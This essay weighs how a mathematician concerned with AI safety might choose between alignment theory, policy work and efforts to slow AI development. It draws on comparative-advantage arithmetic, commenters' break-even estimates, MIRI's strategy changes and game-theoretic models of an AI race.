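80,000 Hours recommends starting from single-player advantage and adjusting for comparative advantage only as far as the evidence allows, because it is much harder to find out how good everyone else would be at every job. Ana would therefore start from policy and move to theory once she has good reason to think someone like Ben will cover policy.

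### What "my skills are in mathematics" proves

A mathematician who says this might mean that she would be useless at anything else. If she would produce 3 units in theory and none in policy or slowdown work, she should do theory, provided that there is a position for her and she wouldn't displace someone better.

But most people with a mathematics degree can do other useful work. Kosoy told Petillo that she had a long career in the software industry, where she led teams, managed research and development, and had her own startup. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of writing on hiring in the field, research managers are particularly hard to find, and a good one need not be a great researcher. So Kosoy had more options than mathematics and politics. The lack of an obvious runner-up is a stronger reason for her to work on the learning-theoretic agenda than her skill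 at mathematics.

More often the speaker means that she is better at mathematics than the other people who might do the job, which shows only personal fit. Suppose theory turns out to be worth a fifth of what the table assumed, so that Ana would produce 1 unit and Ben and Chen 0.2 each. Ana is still five times as good at theory as they are, but the group now does better with Ana in policy, Ben in theory and Chen in slowdown work (6 + 0.2 + 3 = 9.2) than with the old arrangement (1 + 5 + 3 = 9). Ana should move to policy once theory is worth less than a quarter of what the table assumed, even though her skills haven't changed.

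To conclude from her skills that she should do theory, a researcher must also believe that one more theorist would be valuable enough, and that she can find a post or a grant, or afford to work without one. If she is leaving a policy job to someone else, she must also believe that her replacement won't be so much worse at it that the loss outweighs what she adds to theory. These are claims about the world that she can't check by looking at her exam results.

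She also has to compare herself with the right people. In 2018 80,000 Hours had the impression that skill in mathematics was relatively common among effective altruists, who try to find the ways of doing the most good and whom AI safety organisations often hire. A mathematician who stands out at her university may be ordinary among applicants from this community. Conversely, if her friends are all exceptional mathematicians, she may rule herself out of theory even though her ability is rare in the field. Many people also belong to more than one community, so a specialist in learning theory could compare herself both with alignment researchers and with academics who have never thought about alignment but might start.

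### Gathering evidence

Predicting who will be good at a job is difficult even for employers. 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* cites a meta-analysis of selection tests that draws on hundreds of studies. Structured interviews did best, with a correlation of 0.42 with later performance, which means they account for about 18 per cent (0.42 squared) of the differences in performance. The correlation was 0.33 for sample tasks and only 0.19 for unstructured interviews, which 80,000 Hours considers the closest of these methods to going with one's gut.

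80,000 Hours recommends starting with the quickest tests. A person reads about a field for a few hours, talks to people who work in it, and then tries a project lasting one to four weeks. She commits to an internship or a degree of 2 to 24 months only after that. A mathematician might spend two weeks on a small open problem in learning theory and two weeks on a memo about a real bill, then ask people who hire in each field what they think. 80,000 Hours suggests averaging at least five opinions. She can stop testing once the results no longer change her ranking.

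Short projects are probably a better test of aptitude for policy than for theory. An experienced legislative aide can judge a memo in an afternoon, but two weeks of theory may produce nothing that anyone can judge. MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. The interviewees said that even a three-month fellowship is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who works well only under close supervision. Some still wanted four-week work trials so that they could assess more people. A mathematician might learn in four weeks that she hates the work, but she couldn't conclude that she will never have an important idea.

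Writing a memo also tests only some of the skills that policy work requires. MATS Research's interviewees thought that successful candidates also build relationships with people who disagree with them, accept partial wins and put up with frustrating processes. They recommended placing people in a congressional office, think tank or agency, because much of what they need to know can't be learned by reading.

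A mathematician looking for a longer trial could start with the programmes that leaders of AI safety organisations mentioned in 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025). BlueDot's courses came first, followed by the Talos Fellowship and MATS. She shouldn't read much into a rejection. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, that reviewers at the most popular ones have very little time for each application, and that similar programmes may look for different things.

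Trials mostly teach a person about her own abilities. To learn about other people's, she can ask a hiring manager about the runner-up, including what that person would do if turned down. 80,000 Hours also suggests asking how large a yearly donation the organisation would accept in place of her work. If a policy institute would accept $150,000 a year in place of her work and $120,000 in place of the runner-up's, her advantage is worth about $30,000 a year to the institute. The answer is only as reliable as the institute's judgement, and a manager who wants to hire her may flatter her.

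The comparison is easiest for two people who know each other and are considering the same two jobs. In the early days of 80,000 Hours, Todd and someone called Matt were each deciding whether to run the organisation or earn money to fund it. They decided that Todd would be better at running it and that Matt could earn more, so it was best for Todd to be chief executive, even though earning might have been Todd's better option if he had considered only himself.

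Someone who doesn't know the other candidates has to rely on surveys, and recent ones give a mathematician some reason to consider policy. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* expects between 2,000 and 2,500 people to complete technical research fellowships in 2026, and guesses that the number for policy and governance fellowships will be in the mid-hundreds. It also mentions unpublished data that suggest a strong need for people with both technical understanding and policy knowledge. MATS Research's interviewees had met many technically strong candidates who didn't know which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch, so a mathematician who learned these things would be unusual.

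The evidence for this is thin, however. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports less confidence about policy than about any other part of the field, and MATS Research interviewed fewer people in policy. The figures for research fellowships also don't separate theorists from experimenters, so theorists could be scarce even if researchers in general are not.

MATS Research found that technical organisations currently prefer people who can quickly run experiments on an established agenda, which puts a theorist at a disadvantage. But most of them expected people who can create entirely new lines of research to become more valuable within two years. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* also reports that hiring managers struggled to find people who could lead work independently. These findings may be more encouraging for a mathematician with her own research programme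 than for one who needs somebody to give her a problem.

Surveys of employers also miss work that no one is hiring for, such as the third post that Kosoy's group couldn't fund, however valuable it might be. And a shortage may end before a newcomer has trained to fill it, so 80,000 Hours advises people to consider who is likely to join the field later as well as who is in it now.

### Deciding that the work you enjoy matters most

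Even with good evidence, people can easily reason their way to the job they already wanted. *Personal fit is different from the thing that you already like* describes newcomers to effective altruism who had studied climate change or gender equality and felt motivated to work on it. They took this as proof of excellent personal fit, and concluded that this work was the most useful thing they could do. The essay suggests that many of them overestimated their fit, underestimated how much careers differ in impact, or cared more about a particular cause than about doing the most good. One commenter noted that people who reason like this often rely on something vague that they can claim to know better than anyone else. Personal fit is easy to use this way because people can rate their own as highly as they need to justify the job they want.

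An obvious worry about theory is that the work a researcher already finds fascinating is unlikely to also be what humanity most needs. Kosoy, for example, told Petillo that her interest began as curiosity. She had always been "a math nerd", and when she came across a paper by Jürgen Schmidhuber and Marcus Hutter, she thought it was "really cool" that mathematical frameworks for general intelligence existed. She became convinced of the danger later, when she saw that nothing in the mathematics required an AI system to care about people.

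But her curiosity may also be why she looked at the problem closely enough to see the danger. Her motives don't affect whether her arguments about extrapolation and fatal errors are sound. They matter more when others have to trust her judgement, for example on how likely her programme is to succeed. A funder might give her estimate less weight than one from a learning theorist with no stake in the programme.

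Other commenters on the essay argued that motivation is part of fit, since someone who goes into AI safety out of duty has to compete with people who already have expertise and whose interest in the subject makes it easy to work hard. 80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* similarly would almost never encourage anyone to pursue a career they dislike, because success usually takes years and they probably won't stay that long. It also warns that excitement doesn't reliably predict success. A mathematician who enjoys theory is therefore more likely to stick with it, but their enjoyment doesn't show that theory is important.

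*Personal fit is different from the thing that you already like* recommends finding the high-impact options first and considering personal fit afterwards. Before starting a trial, a mathematician could also write down which results would make her leave theory. People who prefer policy should do the same, because enjoying argument and influence can just as easily lead someone to decide that legislation matters most. MIRI's turn to policy is harder to explain by personal preference, since its leaders were giving up the kind of work they had done for years.

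### Switching and dividing one's time

Changing fields is hard, and comparing what someone could eventually achieve in each field leaves out this difficulty. A mathematician who moves into American policy may have to live in Washington, and a European role would probably require living in Brussels. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, some government posts also require citizenship, a security clearance or a degree in law or policy.

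Suppose a researcher would produce 5 units of useful work a year in theory. In policy she would produce 1 unit a year for three years while she learned the job, and 6 units a year after that. Over 10 years she would produce 50 units in theory and 45 in policy. The totals would be equal after 15 years, so switching makes sense only if she expects to have longer than that before her work stops mattering. Someone with a short timeline has a strong reason to stay in the field where she is already productive, whichever it is.

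The years she has already spent on mathematics matter to her choice only because of the skills they gave her, which may be useful elsewhere. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Greg Lewis, a doctor who concluded that he could do more good outside clinical medicine. Few researchers in his community had medical training, so he thought he probably had a comparative advantage in research on biological risks. Similarly, a mathematician in policy could work on the technical definitions that lawyers find hard to write.

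The time and effort of switching fields also make people slower to respond to one another. Ben may agree that the group needs him in policy but need three years to become useful there. During those years Ana may do more good in policy than in theory, but once Ben is ready, she would have to spend time and effort switching back. If she expects him to be ready soon, she might do better to stay in theory and accept a gap in policy for a while.

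A gradual change is less risky than resigning first. Kosoy began her unpaid research while still working in software. MIRI later paid her for some of it, and support from the Long-Term Future Fund then allowed her to go full time. She had therefore already done a good deal of the work before she gave up her other job.

A mathematician can also split her time between fields. Suppose her first four days of theory each week produce 1.1 units each over a year, and the fifth, when she is tired of the problem, produces 0.6. Five days of theory then produce 5 units. If she could produce 0.9 units by spending the fifth day advising a policy institute, her total would rise to 5.3. 80,000 Hours argues that a community gets much of the benefit of expertise from having a couple of experts in each area to advise everyone else. One day a week may be enough for that advising.

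Dividing her time between fields works badly if each hour she spends in a field is worth more than the last. If the value of her work grew with the square of the time she spent on it, splitting her time equally between two equally valuable fields would produce a quarter of the full value in each, or half as much in total as specialising. This may be true of mathematical research when a proof requires her to keep many details in mind, and of political work that depends on being present when a decision comes up. Spending a day reviewing a bill's technical clauses would interrupt her research much less than trying to build relationships with legislators.

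## Buying time compared with using it

A mathematician who could do either job still has to compare a year of theory with the delay she might cause by spending that year working to slow AI down. In November 2022 Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez argued on LessWrong that for many alignment researchers the delay is worth more. They had previously urged nearly every technical person they met to work on the core problems of alignment. Now they wanted 40 to 60 per cent of alignment researchers to work on buying time, which they defined as work that mainly helps by postponing dangerous AI so that others can do more safety work first. They thought about 20 per cent were already doing so. Wasil also posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, as *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (Akash, 2022), and people argued about it in the comments on both sites.

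The essay assumes that companies will probably build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, within 5 to 15 years, and that existing approaches to alignment will probably fail. Most of its proposals target AI companies, because its three writers admitted that they knew less about governments. They wanted alignment researchers to meet people at these companies and address their actual doubts. They wanted tests for dangerous behaviour, so that a company would hold back any model that failed and perhaps warn its rivals. They also wanted papers that make vague worries precise, such as Alex Turner's on why optimal agents tend to seek power. Turner's paper is itself theory, so a mathematician could in principle buy time by proving a theorem, if people at an AI company read it and slowed down as a result.

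### What a month of delay is worth

Delaying AI is attractive mainly because it helps every alignment researcher at once. Emrik, a commenter on Akash's post, expressed this as a formula. If AI will arrive in n months, a researcher of average ability who works on alignment contributes n months of work. If she instead delays AI by m months while p people work on alignment, she adds m × p months. With 120 months left and 300 colleagues, she breaks even if her ten years of work delay AI by 120/300 = 0.4 months, or only about 12 days.

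The formula assumes that her colleagues are as productive as she is and that a month of their work later is as good as a month of hers now. It doesn't include an estimate of how hard it is to delay AI by 12 days. In a footnote, Larsen and colleagues guessed that each hour an alignment researcher spends on buying time adds 1.5 to 5 hours of quality-adjusted research, though they were already revising the calculation. At that rate, 120 months of her work would add 180 to 600 researcher-months. To add that much with 300 colleagues, she would have to delay AI by 0.6 to 2 months.

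Another commenter, Linch, found the essay intuitively convincing but thought the numbers supported the opposite conclusion. About 300 people worked on alignment and perhaps 30,000 on advancing AI, so an average person should be 100 times less effective at buying time than at research. This follows if progress depends only on how many people work on it, and one person pushing against it cancels out one person pushing for it. Our researcher then removes one part in 30,000 of the effort. Over 120 months she delays AI by 120/30,000 = 0.004 months, or about three hours. That gives her 300 colleagues a total of 1.2 extra researcher-months, in exchange for the 120 months of research she gave up.

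The two calculations differ only in leverage, meaning how many people's progress one slowdown worker can hold back. Linch's calculation assumes a leverage of 1. She needs 100 to break even, and the footnote implies 150 to 500. A leverage of 1 is too low for anyone who succeeds, because a chief executive can stop thousands of people's work with a single decision. But most people who try to influence such a decision will fail, and the average leverage has to include them.

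Emrik replied that the number of people advancing AI should drop out of the comparison, because they make alignment research less likely to succeed too. Linch disagreed, arguing that if aligning a system were as easy as installing a free software package, the big companies would all do it and might even thank you. Asking them to stop building AGI goes against what they want, and it gets harder as more people's careers depend on AI. Linch seems right. Emrik's formula already accounts for how fast the people advancing AI bring it closer, since that determines n, but it leaves out how strongly they would resist a delay.

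Thomas Larsen later discussed the essay with John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, while Wasil moderated. Wentworth thought that 80 per cent of the value lay in working out which people have to make which decisions, and then reaching those people. He compared general outreach to a programmer who spends a week making slow code 0.3 per cent faster without first finding out which part is slow. Larsen agreed that he was probably making this mistake, but he thought the key decisions mattered so much that even indirect influence on them was worth having. He imagined an ordinary OpenAI employee who tests a model during training, sees its intelligence rise rapidly past the human level and stops the run. OpenAI warns DeepMind, and both companies pause and use the AI they already have to work on alignment. They have perhaps six months to do this before anyone else catches up.

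Wentworth doubted that large organisations behave this way. He thought that once a company has more than about ten people, employees tend to do whatever visibly earns rewards, so they would build products that pass the tests whether or not the products are safe. An agreement not to publish new methods would work better, because anyone can see when a company breaks it. If he is right, leverage varies so much that the average is a poor guide, since one person who persuades the right executive may buy weeks and a hundred people who give talks may buy no time at all.

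Even a long delay is worth less than it sounds if few people use it. If every leading developer had matched Anthropic's six-week postponement in November 2026, and this had delayed AGI by six weeks, 300 researchers would have gained about 420 researcher-months, roughly what three or four people work in ten years. The field has grown since 2022, which makes a delay more valuable. With 3,000 researchers, the break-even delay falls to 0.04 months, a little over a day. But Linch's objection would be just as strong if the number of people advancing AI had also grown tenfold.

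### Attempts that bring AI closer

In these calculations, the worst that someone working to slow AI down can do is waste her time. The commenter habryka thought such work could easily do harm, and that the world would get "a lot worse" if more people followed the essay's advice. People who hear how powerful AI will be often want to help build it, so that they have a say in how it is used. Wentworth's example was Elon Musk, who took the danger seriously early on and responded by funding OpenAI. Others had joined AI companies to gain influence and, in habryka's view, had mostly helped them build AGI sooner. Campaigning also tempts people to exaggerate, which drives away the most honest people.

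Larsen and colleagues had expected some of this. They wanted only people with good judgement, a strong grasp of the technical arguments and experienced advisers to approach capabilities researchers. They thought most machine-learning researchers had never seriously considered some well-supported arguments about AI risk, and that honest conversations would also show alignment researchers where they were wrong. Jan Kulveit thought the essay had reinvented AI governance without finding out what people in that field already knew, and that anyone it persuaded to switch was probably a poor fit for the work.

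Even a moderate chance of backfiring can greatly reduce a campaign's expected benefit. Suppose a campaign has a 60 per cent chance of delaying AI by a month and a 40 per cent chance of hastening it by a month. The expected delay is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 months, half of what our researcher needs to break even. Technical research can backfire too, since alignment methods sometimes make AI more capable.

Larsen thought the strongest objection was that less careful companies might overtake those that slowed down. The essay's guess was that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were more than six months ahead of such rivals. If only those three stopped, and their lead was six months, 300 researchers could gain 6 × 300 = 1,800 researcher-months before a rival caught up, as much as 15 researchers do in ten years. The essay therefore favors measures that slow the whole field, such as publishing less, or independent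 audits that new companies would also have to accept. It also treats some risk that a worse company will build AGI first as acceptable, because it attributes most of the danger to nobody knowing how to align AGI, but this reply only works if somebody uses the extra months to find out how.

### If a few researchers do most of the work

Larsen and colleagues thought it plausible that the best alignment researchers are more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one. If so, their argument for buying time is much stronger for most people. Suppose that 30 of the 300 researchers are each worth 100 of the others. In a month the field does as much as 30 × 100 + 270 = 3,270 ordinary researchers. An ordinary researcher then breaks even by delaying AI 120/3,270 = 0.037 months, or about 27 hours, while one of the best 30 would have to delay it by 3.7 months. So the best people should do research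 while many of the others buy time for them.

Max Clarke used a similar idea to answer Linch, suggesting that perhaps only 30 people were really advancing alignment and 3,000 advancing AI. An average person's push would then delay AI by 120/3,000 = 0.04 months, just over the 0.037 months an ordinary researcher needs to justify leaving research. But if the best researchers are worth 50 ordinary ones instead of 100, she needs 0.068 months and should stay. Nobody has measured the differences between alignment researchers precisely enough to choose between 50 and 100.

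A newcomer also doesn't know which group she will belong to. The essay suggests that 6 to 12 months of trying to solve alignment often shows whether someone has a reasonable chance of being among the best. But it also says that it is extremely hard to tell which of the top tenth of junior researchers will turn out to be exceptional. If our mathematician has a 1 in 10 chance, by her own estimate, of joining the best 30, her expected output is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9 times that of an ordinary researcher. That is the field's average, so her break-even goes back up to 0.4 months. This gives her a reason to find out how good she is before she gives up research.

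Talent for buying time may be just as unequal. Emrik thought it might be more so, because it depends on social influence, and people who already have influence find it easier to get more. According to the essay, a typical participant in a research training programme can be expected to explain the dangers clearly, organise a good meeting or write a useful paper, but not to come up with a major new idea. It adds that some of the harder ways of buying time might need rarer talent than routine alignment research does. If so, an ordinary researcher who leaves theory may have very little influence on when AI arrives.

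### Late months and early ideas

The essay also argues that an extra year just before AGI arrives is worth more than a year now, because there will be more alignment researchers, they will understand the problem better, and they will know what kind of system companies are about to build. AI assistants may speed them up too. According to *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a rough research note, the effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. If alignment research grew at those rates from 300 people, it would have about 780 to 2,800 after ten years. Our researcher could then break even by buying one to five days just before AGI.

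One commenter asked what buying time "at the end" could mean, since any delay postpones the arrival of advanced AI. The difference is what researchers can study during the extra time. If a company stops when it is about to release a dangerous model, researchers gain months with a system very like the one they need to align. If progress slows a little from today, the extra time is spread over the decade, mostly while AI is still fairly weak. This matters less to a theorist who works on ideal agents than to an experimenter. The commenter Mau pointed out that the two kinds of delay can also conflict, because a cautious company that slows down now may use up the lead it would need to stop later.

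Early research has an advantage because other people can build on it. Suppose a theorist has ten years to work and spends the first five on an idea that makes 300 colleagues 1 per cent more productive for the remaining 60 months. She adds 0.01 × 300 × 60 = 180 researcher-months, more than the 120 she would contribute in ten years of average work.

### Dividing 300 people between the two jobs

The break-even calculation applies to one person's choice while her colleagues carry on with research. If they all followed her into slowdown work, nobody would be left to use the time, and Kosoy's question about what the time is for would have no answer. Theory and slowdown work are complements because extra years let each theorist achieve more, so those years are worth more when there are more theorists.

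Suppose N people can each do theory or slowdown work, AI is T years away, and each slowdown worker delays it by k years. If x people do theory, they have T + k(N − x) years, so the theory they do, in person-years, is

x(T + k(N − x)).

This is greatest when x = N/2 + T/(2k), or when x = N (everyone does theory) if that formula gives more than N. The table shows the best division of 300 people with ten years left. All the numbers are illustrative.

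| Delay per slowdown worker | Theorists | Slowdown workers | Total delay | Theory done (person-years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.033 years (0.4 months) or less | 300 | 0 | none | 3,000 |
| 0.05 years (0.6 months) | 250 | 50 | 2.5 years | 3,125 |
| 0.1 years (1.2 months) | 200 | 100 | 10 years | 4,000 |
| 0.167 years (2 months) | 180 | 120 | 20 years | 5,400 |

The threshold in the first row is the 0.4 months from the break-even calculation. Under Linch's assumptions, each person doing slowdown work buys only 0.004 months, so all 300 people should do theory. In the second row, moving 50 people to slowdown work raises the total by only about 4 per cent.

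The formula always puts at least half of the people on theory, however much time each slowdown worker can buy. The footnote's estimate of 1.5 to 5 hours corresponds roughly to the second and last rows, so it supports putting between 17 and 40 per cent of researchers on buying time. Larsen and colleagues thought 20 per cent were already doing that, and they wanted 40 to 60 per cent. To justify more than 40 per cent, they have to assume that some researchers are more talented than others. If 30 people are each worth 100 of the others, all 270 of the others should work on a slowdown once each of them can delay AI by about 32 hours.

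The model's least realistic assumption is that the last slowdown worker delays AI as much as the first. In the bottom row, 120 people hold AI back for 20 years. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, gives his own views in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He thinks a large group of countries could use controls on computing power to prevent the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, but that doing so for decades would be much harder because algorithms would keep improving. If slowdown workers can delay AI by at most three years in total, and each adds two months, 18 are enough and the other 282 people should do theory.

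Carlsmith also estimates how quickly research has to progress for a delay to be worthwhile. Every year without safe superintelligence, people die whom it might have saved, and humanity runs perhaps a 0.1 per cent risk of some other existential catastrophe. He concludes that another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, depending on which of these harms one counts. He thinks a reduction of that size is easy to achieve each year for some years, though maybe not for decades. But the risk won't fall just because time passes. He supports serious work on a slowdown and disagrees with advocates who want the field to give up technical research for it.

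### Steps that extra people cannot shorten

In the model, 300 people working for one year produce as much theory as 10 people working for 30 years. Nate Soares of MIRI thinks this is badly wrong for alignment, because some steps have to be done in sequence and extra people can't shorten them. The calendar time these steps need is called serial time.

Soares gives a deliberately simple example. Suppose that aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Many people can share 900 of them, in pieces that take five years each. The other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years, however many people help. If AGI is 26 years away, anyone who brings it two years closer leaves too little time to solve those four problems, even if they also finish all 900 person-years of the shared work. Soares was criticising researchers who make AI more capable and defend this by saying that they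 help alignment even more.

He expects theory to need the most serial time. Someone may have to spend years alone rebuilding the basic concepts of a subject, as he thinks Einstein did for general relativity. Sometimes a field has to develop around slightly wrong ideas before a new generation, trained in those ideas, can replace them. Many people can study the behaviour of existing models at the same time. One commenter noted that his examples came from mathematics and theoretical work, and that engineering is much easier to divide. Experiments also have some steps that must happen in order. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, an article from the research institute Epoch AI, points out that more chips allow more training runs at once, but parts of each run still have to wait for earlier parts.

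Serial time can greatly change the best division of people. Suppose the work takes Soares's 1,000 person-years, but there are 300 people and only ten years left. Over 25 years, four people could solve the slow problems and 36 could do everything else. The remaining 260 would have to delay AGI by 15 years, or about three weeks each. With the same delay per worker, the earlier formula would assign about 237 people to theory. They would do more than 3,200 person-years of work in under 14 years, but AGI would arrive with all four slow problems unsolved.

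If the other 260 can't buy 15 years, this kind of theory will not be finished in time. Soares has since moved further from this kind of work. According to Carlsmith, he and Yudkowsky now think that people shouldn't attempt technical alignment at humanity's current intelligence, and should first use a pause to make humans smarter. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade if it relies on improving biological brains. He would rather use the time for research on AI systems, with AI doing much of the work because human researchers are "extremely scarce and slow".

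A mathematician who still thinks the slow problems are worth attempting has a reason to start now, because those problems need serial time and later recruits can't make up for years in which nobody worked on them. But that reason applies to very few people. In the example, four people are enough for the slow problems and 36 for the rest, so a 41st theorist would do more good by helping to buy the 15 years.

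## The case for putting policy or a slowdown first

The leaders of MIRI, including its president, Soares, came to favour slowing AI down because they think nobody will finish alignment theory in time unless governments first stop the development of more capable systems.

This pessimism about theory is one premise of the case for putting policy or a slowdown first. The case also assumes that someone can influence governments or AI companies, since switching from theory to policy would be pointless if policy work were hopeless too. It gives a researcher reason to switch only if researchers are among the people who can have that influence. Otherwise she could leave the job to professional campaigners and continue working on theory. A separate premise is that some of the dangers from advanced AI aren't technical, which would matter even if the theorists succeeded.

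### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI has changed its plans several times. According to its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024), Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. He came to think he had been completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it mainly built a community of people who cared about the risks from smarter-than-human AI. It took up agent foundations in 2013, and in 2017 it moved its main effort to new projects that involved much more engineering. Soares wrote in December 2020 that this research push had "largely failed".

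In the update, MIRI announced that it would probably prioritize policy and communications over research from then on. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better and could keep it away from careless people. If politicians wouldn't go that far, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the laws and technology needed to shut down a dangerous project later. MIRI would still support some alignment research, but it was less hopeful that the work would succeed unless policy gave the field more time.

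MIRI's leaders had lost hope in a technical solution and had found that people outside the field took the danger more seriously than they expected. According to Stewart, who relaunched MIRI's newsletter in 2024, an article by Yudkowsky was the most viewed page on *TIME*'s website for a week and prompted questions at a White House briefing. In December 2023 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, attended a Senate forum where Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, began by asking everyone for their probability of a doomsday scenario.

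They described such policy efforts in the update as "very unlikely to save us" and preferred them only because every other plan looked worse. Their decision is therefore better evidence of their pessimism about the technical prospects than of a treaty's chances.

It is also weaker evidence against mathematical theory than it first appears. Soares gave up on the engineering-heavy programme, and Kosoy's approach differs from both of MIRI's. In the comments on MIRI (2025), a fundraising appeal, an employee giving a personal view called the earlier agent foundations work a "slam dunk" because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The employee thought the later research push had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. Still, influencing how people discuss agents is far less than making a machine safe. At the end of 2024 MIRI judged that research in the whole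 field, not just its own, had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster.

Whether alignment research is progressing too slowly depends on when dangerous AI will arrive. In autumn 2023 MIRI polled most of its researchers on when they expected AGI, and the median answer was in nine years. At about that time, Kosoy told Petillo that dangerous AI was probably several decades away. This difference alone could have led Kosoy and the MIRI researchers to choose different work.

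Not all of MIRI's staff agreed with the change. One wrote in a footnote to the update that research was MIRI's comparative advantage in the medium to long term. This person wanted technical work that would help regulators, including theoretical frameworks drawn from agent foundations. Over the following one to three years, they expected to achieve more by persuading decision-makers at AI companies and building a scientific consensus about the risks than by winning substantial regulation.

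MIRI spent most of 2024 hiring and training people for new teams, including the Technical Governance Team, which studies how governments could halt AI development and verify that everyone had stopped. Aaron Scher joined the team in July 2024 after doing independent alignment research (MIRI, *Aaron Scher*). In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the team compared several futures, including light regulation much like today's and a world in which countries sabotage one another's AI projects. It considered all of them unacceptably dangerous except one in which countries build an "off switch" for AI development and then use it.

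In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. MIRI's governance team drafted an international agreement, Bourgon testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons, and Scher spoke to the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers about how to verify limits on AI. Several members of the US Congress told MIRI that the book had affected their thinking. MIRI, which spent about $7.1 million that year, acknowledged that it didn't yet know how much of this would lead to action.

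By the middle of 2026, MIRI had little action to report. *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) lists a new daily news service, an article in *The Hill* calling on the United States to lead a global halt, and six governance papers for a machine-learning conference. In April, more than two years after Senator Chuck Schumer had asked his guests about doomsday, Senator Bernie Sanders held a public forum on the existential threat from AI and said the Senate had not seriously discussed it. MIRI has shown that a small research organisation can get politicians to listen, but the governments it talks to haven't halted any AI development.

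### Dangers that remain if alignment succeeds

A perfect method for making AI do what its users intend would work just as well for a dictator. *We won't solve non-alignment problems by doing research* (Michael Dickens, 2025) lists other dangers that such a method might not address. People could gradually lose their influence over a world that AI systems run. AI systems might be able to suffer, and nobody would know how to treat them. Conflicts between powerful AIs could cause enormous suffering. Humanity could also use its new power to pursue immoral goals.

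Dickens argues that if AI transforms the world within ten years, research won't solve these problems first. Many of them are partly philosophical, and philosophers have made little progress on some comparable questions in 300 years. Nobody can tell how close they are to an answer. A mistake on any one of the problems could also be catastrophic, and most research addresses only one. To illustrate with invented numbers, if there were five independent problems and researchers had an even chance of solving each in time, they would have a 1 in 32 chance of solving all five.

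He considers four alternatives. People could study which approach is most likely to help with all the problems at once, but at some point they have to choose one and pursue it. They could pause AI development until they have answers. They could build AI of roughly human ability, have it work on the problems, and then pause before anyone builds something much stronger. Or they could try to design a superintelligence that would solve philosophy and act on the results, though experts would struggle to train it because they can't agree on, for example, whether Kant was better than Hume.

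Dickens prefers a pause, but with little enthusiasm. He doubts that anyone can achieve one, though he has stronger doubts about every other option. AI companies at least work on alignment, but they mostly ignore problems such as AI welfare and the suffering of wild animals, so a pause would make more difference to those. However, most people don't care much about these problems and may not use the extra years to think about them. An aligned superintelligence might even handle them better than humans would.

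One commenter replied that if researchers can give a superintelligence good values, it will probably solve the remaining problems itself. Dickens answered that people use "alignment" to mean either that an AI works out what is right and does it, or that it does what people want. He thinks almost nobody is working on the first. Kosoy's proposal, in which an AI infers what its user values, is of the second kind, so even if it succeeded completely, it would not settle which users should have such an AI or what they may do with it. Another commenter thought that several items on the list are solvable and mostly a matter of governance. If so, policy work on them is more promising than research.

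A mathematician could accept all of this and keep working on theory, because an unaligned AI may kill everyone before the other problems matter. Dickens's argument is more persuasive to someone who expects companies to solve alignment without her help.

### Reasons people gave for not trying

For years, many people who feared AI hardly considered slowing it down. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, collected their reasons and found most of them weak. She mainly objects to a double standard, in which people who had spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence dismissed coordinating large numbers of people as delusional. She tentatively guesses that some attempts to slow AI are worthwhile, but she could go either way.

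Grace argued that societies hold back valuable technologies all the time, in reply to people who told her that nobody can. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Scientists in many countries avoid cloning humans, though no treaty requires them to. These examples show that delay is possible, but the vaccine ban also shows how much harm it can do. AI may also be harder to delay than human cloning, because nobody was investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year in cloning.

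Others feared that ignorant regulators would write the wrong rules. Grace thinks this matters less for a slowdown than for most policies, because badly aimed rules unintentionally slow things down every day. That seems right about speed, but a clumsy rule could also slow alignment research, in which case the extra months would be worth much less.

Grace takes the most trouble over the objection that careful people would lose an arms race to careless ones. In her model of an ordinary arms race, building weapons costs 1 unit, and a side that builds alone takes the other side's 10 units, so each side should build whatever the other does. She then supposes that if anyone builds, there is a 50 per cent chance that both sides lose everything. The table shows what one side can expect to gain or lose. The numbers are illustrative.

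| | Rival builds | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You wait | −10 | 0 |

Each side now does best to wait if its rival waits, and loses less by building if its rival builds. Keeping an agreement to wait is therefore in both sides' interests, provided each trusts the other to keep it.

With the other numbers unchanged, building is the better response to a rival who waits if the chance of disaster is below 45 per cent. Grace cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 5 to 10 per cent, which would make the game an arms race again. In the model, however, extinction is no worse than losing 10 units of property to a rival. If it is as bad as losing 100 units, the threshold falls from 45 to about 8 per cent. People who disagree about whether there is an AI race may be disagreeing about how likely disaster is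 and how bad it would be.

Grace also describes a more detailed model in which unaligned AI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and the rival puts all its effort into speed. Even then, the best choice is to put everything into safety and give up any chance of being first, because half of the safety work also protects the rival's AI, and that protection is worth more than winning. This result supports theory at least as much as a slowdown, since it depends on somebody producing safety research that a rival can use.

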